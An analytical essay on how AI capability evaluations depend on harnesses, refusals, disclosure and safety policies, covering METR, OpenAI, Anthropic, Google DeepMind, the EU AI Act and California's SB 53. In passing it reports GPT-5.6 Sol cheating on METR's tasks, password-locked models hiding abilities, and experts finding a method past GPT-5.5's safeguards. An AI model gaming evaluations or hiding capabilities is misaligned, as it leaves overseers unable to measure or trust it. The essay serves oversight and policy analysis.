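Suppose a newspaper reports that "GPT-5.6 Sol can work on its own for 11 hours". But the 11 hours are the time a person would need, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's people are skilled professionals, but they are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and they get clearer instructions than most jobs provide. An exact version would be:

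> When METR counts detected cheating as failure, it estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing a self-contained software task that takes a skilled newcomer about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). METR does not consider the estimate robust.

That is too long for a headline, but a short one can be accurate if it claims less: "New OpenAI model cheated too often for testers to measure its limit".

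"Meta's new model beats GPT-6 at coding" would have been an easy headline to write in September 2026. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had a launch score of 75.4%, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Marie points out that these figures didn't come from one controlled experiment. The evidence supports only this:

Meta announced a DeepSWE score of 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, and OpenAI announced 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have used different set-ups, so the 1.3-point gap does not show which model is better.

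The third headline, "AI chatbots identify illnesses 95% of the time", turns a result about models into a promise to patients. The Oxford trial supports a much less encouraging statement:

Three models from 2024 named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases when researchers gave them complete written scenarios. Members of the public who used the same models on the same scenarios did so in fewer than 35% of cases.

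### What a report must disclose

Readers can make these corrections only if the report contains the details. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts: where the agent's code runs and within what limits, which tools the agent has, how the harness manages context, how the control loop works and when it retries, what the harness logs, how it checks the agent's work, and what the agent may do. They want evaluators to describe the harness but don't prescribe its design.

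*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a similar template for AI agents, which separates the model from its scaffold and from the "world" of tools and information it can reach. An audit using this template found that public reports that AI had solved open mathematical problems lacked information needed to tell the model's contribution from the help it received.

Even a perfect description of the harness wouldn't reveal that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. OpenAI's list addresses this by adding the claim itself, the budget and the validity checks. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, which are sometimes necessary because publishing a private benchmark's tasks would ruin it. But an evaluator can usually name the harness and the budget without revealing any tasks.

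Disclosure also doesn't stop evaluators from trying several harnesses and reporting only the highest-scoring one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Evaluators can reduce it by choosing the harnesses before they see any results, and by keeping records of the settings they tried and discarded, as the International Network recommends.

Missing tasks can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 problems has solved 67% of the full set if the other 23 count as failures.

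METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

At a minimum, a report should therefore give:

- the claim, the layer it refers to, and whether the evaluator wrote it down before testing
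- the model version, reasoning setting, provider and safeguards
- the harness and its version, the tools, how it handles memory, and any changes the evaluator made
- the tasks, including how many the evaluator left out and which ones served for tuning
- the budget and number of attempts per task, the cost, and whether the score was still rising at the largest budget
- the scoring rule, the margin of error, and how the score changes if cheating, refusals and crashes count differently
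- who paid for the test, and whether the developer could edit or block the report

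## Safeguards, safety policies and laws

Developers use capability scores to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and some governments now require them to explain how they decide. Confusing the model with the system around it can lead to a bad release decision. A filter can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a harness written after release can give a model abilities it never showed in testing.

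### A biology test with refusals

One of OpenAI's tests for biological weapons risk has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems that people usually learn to solve only by doing the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the warning line is 80%, a baseline taken from experts' most common answers.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65%, well below the threshold. It had received no credit for questions it refused or deliberately answered only in part. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 83.8%, above the threshold.

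The model's ability probably lies between the two figures, which differ because it refused 18.8% of the questions. It got 65 / 81.2 ≈ 80% of the others right, so if it could have done equally well on the refused questions, it would have scored almost exactly 80% overall. If it could only have guessed among the four options, it would have scored 65 + 18.8 / 4 ≈ 70%. The refused questions may also be harder than the rest, so arithmetic can't show whether the model belongs above or below the line.

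OpenAI compares the higher score with the warning line, which is a sensible precaution when the worst mistake is missing a dangerous ability. The higher score is not useful for ranking models, though, because a model that refused every question would get 100%.

Counting refusals as failures would make the safety decision circular. The safeguards would lower the score below the danger threshold, and the developer would conclude that the model wasn't dangerous and so didn't need safeguards.

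### Tests with the safeguards reduced

It is better to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside evaluators a "railfree" version, which apparently rarely or never refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested it alongside two pre-release versions of the ordinary model, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off.

SecureBio reported its strongest results from these versions. On World-Class Bio, an expert-level benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%, about 9 points more than GPT-5.5. The gain was smaller on a test in which agents reproduce biological AI models from published papers, where the railfree version scored 85% and GPT-5.5 82%. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that its judgement and communication had important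 limitations.

Reporting the best result from any version makes sense for a claim about ability, because removing refusals can change a model in other ways. If OpenAI made the railfree version by further training, its success is only indirect evidence of what the released model can do, as in the password-locking experiments. The extra training might also have damaged some skill, and the ordinary version would then do better at it.

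METR also had both versions but published no separate scores for the railfree one, so its results don't show how much refusals affect performance on software tasks. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for AI self-improvement.

A test with the safeguards on measures what someone can get from the deployed system. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmful requests, monitors the model's internal activity while it writes, scans certain conversations, and looks for suspicious patterns across many of them. These protections vary by customer. Security professionals can apply for access to models with fewer safeguards, and ChatGPT and Codex let users retry a prompt on a less capable model. One customer may therefore get help from GPT-5.6 Sol that another can't, although the weights are the same.

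To claim that safeguards will hold, a developer needs to have skilled people try to get past them, because refusals in a capability test are weak evidence. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A low score caused by refusals therefore supports a claim only about the system with the safeguards it had on the day of the test, not about the model.

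### What three developers promise to test

Leading developers publish policies that set capability thresholds and describe the protection a model needs once it crosses one. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Elicitation before calling a model below a threshold | Allowance for later improvements |
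|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A version with almost no refusals, the highest system settings and the best harnesses available | Treats the result as a lower bound, and tests again after significant changes in deployment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Suitable harnesses and computing power, to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model | Sets warning levels below the critical ones, and tests again after important gains |
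| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no set method | Publishes a new risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models |

OpenAI makes the most specific promise, which is that its tests should approximate everything the attacker in a given scenario could get the model to do. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, because the attacker could fine-tune the model too.

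OpenAI's definition of the Critical level in cybersecurity includes the harness. A model reaches this level if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places GPT-6 Astra at this level "with the right tools and access". A test of Astra without tools could not have shown that it was below the threshold.

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how hard it is to establish that a model is below the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave Sol a large amount of compute and a harness that could pursue many lines of research for days, then checked whether its attacks worked. Sol found serious flaws but never completed a full attack, which OpenAI counts as evidence that it was below Critical. However, OpenAI also calls its evaluations a lower bound on the model's capability. No test had found Sol's limit, so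 the decision rested on a judgement that it was still far enough from the threshold.

Developers can use their own progress as evidence of how well a model automates AI research, which they can't do for the danger of biological weapons. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress to judge how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on outcomes, since it applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. An observed speed-up already includes the effect of every harness the company uses, so nobody has to choose one for a test.

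Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific over time. The first version of its policy, in 2023, set figures, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. The current policy has neither rule. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that even under the first version, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

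Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who can publish their disagreements, but it requires such a review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the AI-research threshold.

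Mowshowitz's objection is convincing on elicitation. If Anthropic tested a model with one attempt per task and a poor harness, a reader could not tell whether it had broken its promise of "significant effort". The same test would clearly break OpenAI's promise to use the best harnesses available.

Many developers promise even less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that seven companies' policies include commitments on elicitation, while twelve cover deployment safeguards. Anthropic is among the seven, probably because of an earlier version of its policy.

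### Allowing for harnesses that don't exist yet

The simplest way to allow for future harnesses is to leave a margin. Google DeepMind sets its "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. But nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, and the company dropped the number because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. A harness can also use up a margin quickly, as when Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench in about a week.

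A developer can also tighten safeguards when it lacks the evidence to rule out a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

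METR tried forecasting in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% reliability, after first checking whether a different harness would raise the figure. Both Codex and a simple harness with compaction seemed to do worse than METR's own, although the task sets weren't identical. OpenAI also assured METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't verify these statements.

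METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress in six months:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points.
2. It moved each starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took a value higher than 97.5% of the projections.

This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks in question. Its later estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is also under 20 hours, although cheating made that estimate unreliable.

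The forecast covered OpenAI's next models, not the same model in a better harness. Still, the bound is five times higher than the measured value, so substantial gains from a better harness could also fit within it. METR warns that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

The remaining option is to test again. OpenAI promises a new assessment when it significantly changes how it deploys a model, for instance by adding major features or allowing fine-tuning. A powerful new agent built by OpenAI can also require its own assessment. But if an outsider releases a better harness, OpenAI's deployment hasn't changed, so the only commitment that applies is a general one to monitor new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

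Google's promise to test updates with "meaningful new capabilities" is also open to interpretation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the current policy, Google would have to test the update only if it also believed that such a jump could undermine its earlier safety judgement. Puzzle scores are weak evidence of weapons-related capabilities, so Google could reasonably decide either way on whether testing was required.

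Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face breach.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the Act's introduction, models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and they need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. If a bank buys a security tool that runs on Model X, the tool is the system.

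Under the EU AI Act, the legal duties for an AI system depend mainly on its use. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, however weak the model inside it. For general-purpose models, the strictest duties depend on capability. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the factors it can consider include the model's access to tools.

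The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning and changes to the harness, tools, prompts and computing budget. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it with a harness and tools equivalent to those in its expected use. Expected use includes the systems they plan to build themselves and any known uses of similar models that they can't rule out for their own.

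The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for gains after the test, and to update their risk report if new tools or new uses undermine its conclusions. METR (2025) turned these duties into a sample policy for developers, which calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities".

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

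### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines "frontier models" as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to detail its compliance plans.

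The Code of Practice sets a standard for elicitation, whereas California leaves the method to each developer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary company policies were a foundation for the law. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore has a vague legal duty, although the public can read the framework and compare it with others.

California's definition also does not account for the harness. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one early agent harness improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. With such a harness, a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations could match one trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ without it. Only the second would count as a frontier model under California's definition, while the EU's lower threshold would cover both.

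Any fixed number will become outdated as training methods improve. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it argued that regulators should be able to update such rules as the technology advances. The law requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Whether to regulate models or systems

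The main argument for regulating models is that one model can end up in thousands of products, and attackers won't submit their harnesses for inspection. A test before release can cover all these uses at once. The developer is also best placed to supply a version for testing that doesn't refuse requests.

The weakness of this approach is that the regulator has to anticipate harnesses nobody has built. If it underestimates how much they will improve a model's capability, a model that passed the test may become dangerous a month later. An overestimate will lead it to restrict models that would never have caused serious harm.

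Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't need to predict any particular harness, because it can require a safety margin and repeat the test. This works as long as the developer controls access to the model and can add a filter or withdraw a feature when a better harness appears. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do this, so an open-weight model needs a larger margin before release and tests that include fine-tuning.

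When rules apply to whole systems, evaluators can test the actual product, with its tools, safeguards and users, instead of guessing how the model will perform in it. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots shows how much users can affect the results. These rules also put duties on the company that makes decisions such as giving an agent access to customers' bank accounts.

Approval of one system is little evidence that another system using the same model is safe. A medical chatbot could pass every test while the same model, in a harness built for hacking, breaks into hospital networks. Requiring a separate test for the second system and holding its builder responsible makes sense when the builder is a business, which a regulator can find and fine, but not when the builder is a criminal.

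Google DeepMind's policy contains a better argument for the system view. The company expects models integrated into a workflow to speed up AI research more than a model alone would. A thief who stole only the weights would therefore get less of the benefit, and the company treats this as a reason against the most expensive security for the weights at its first AI-research threshold. This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, because free, general-purpose harnesses already supply much of what an attacker would need.

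The EU is right to regulate both models and the systems built on them, because the two sets of rules deal with different harms. Rules for models protect better against weapons and cyberattacks, since no regulator will see the most dangerous system. For medical advice or hiring, the harm depends on how a known company uses the model, so rules for systems work better. Both sets of rules are weakest when an outsider builds a new harness for a model that is already on the market. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring developers to rerun their most important safety tests whenever a widely available harness clearly outperforms the one they used.
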